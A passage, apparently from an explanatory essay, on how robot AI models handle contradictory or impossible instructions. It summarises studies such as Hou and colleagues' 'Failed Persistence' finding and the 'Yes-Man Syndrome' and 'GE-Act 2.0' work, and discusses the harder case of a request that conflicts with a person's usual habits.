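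Failing to complete the task didn't mean that a robot had detected the problem. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the contradictory one. On average, its first 20 movements were very similar in both cases, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller with the contradictory instruction. They call this "Failed Persistence" because the robot keeps attempting the task but fails to complete it. Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help, and it reduced one model's success with valid instructions by 39 percentage points. However, these models couldn't object in words, so they could only have shown that they had detected the problem by moving differently.

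*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots decline such requests or ask about them, for example when someone wants a red mug that isn't there or tells the robot to open a window that is already open. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot was reaching for one cup when the command changed to another, and it redirected its arm and picked up the new one. Here the person's latest words conflicted with the robot's own actions, and the latest words were clearly the ones to follow.

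A conflict between a person's words and actions is harder to detect. If someone asks for the red mug on the table and a camera shows no red mug there, the request is impossible whoever makes it. But Alice's assistant can make either toast or cake, and nothing in the kitchen contradicts her request for toast. The assistant has to compare the request with a record of what she usually eats to notice the conflict. Even then, making toast may be right, since she could have decided to change her diet that morning.
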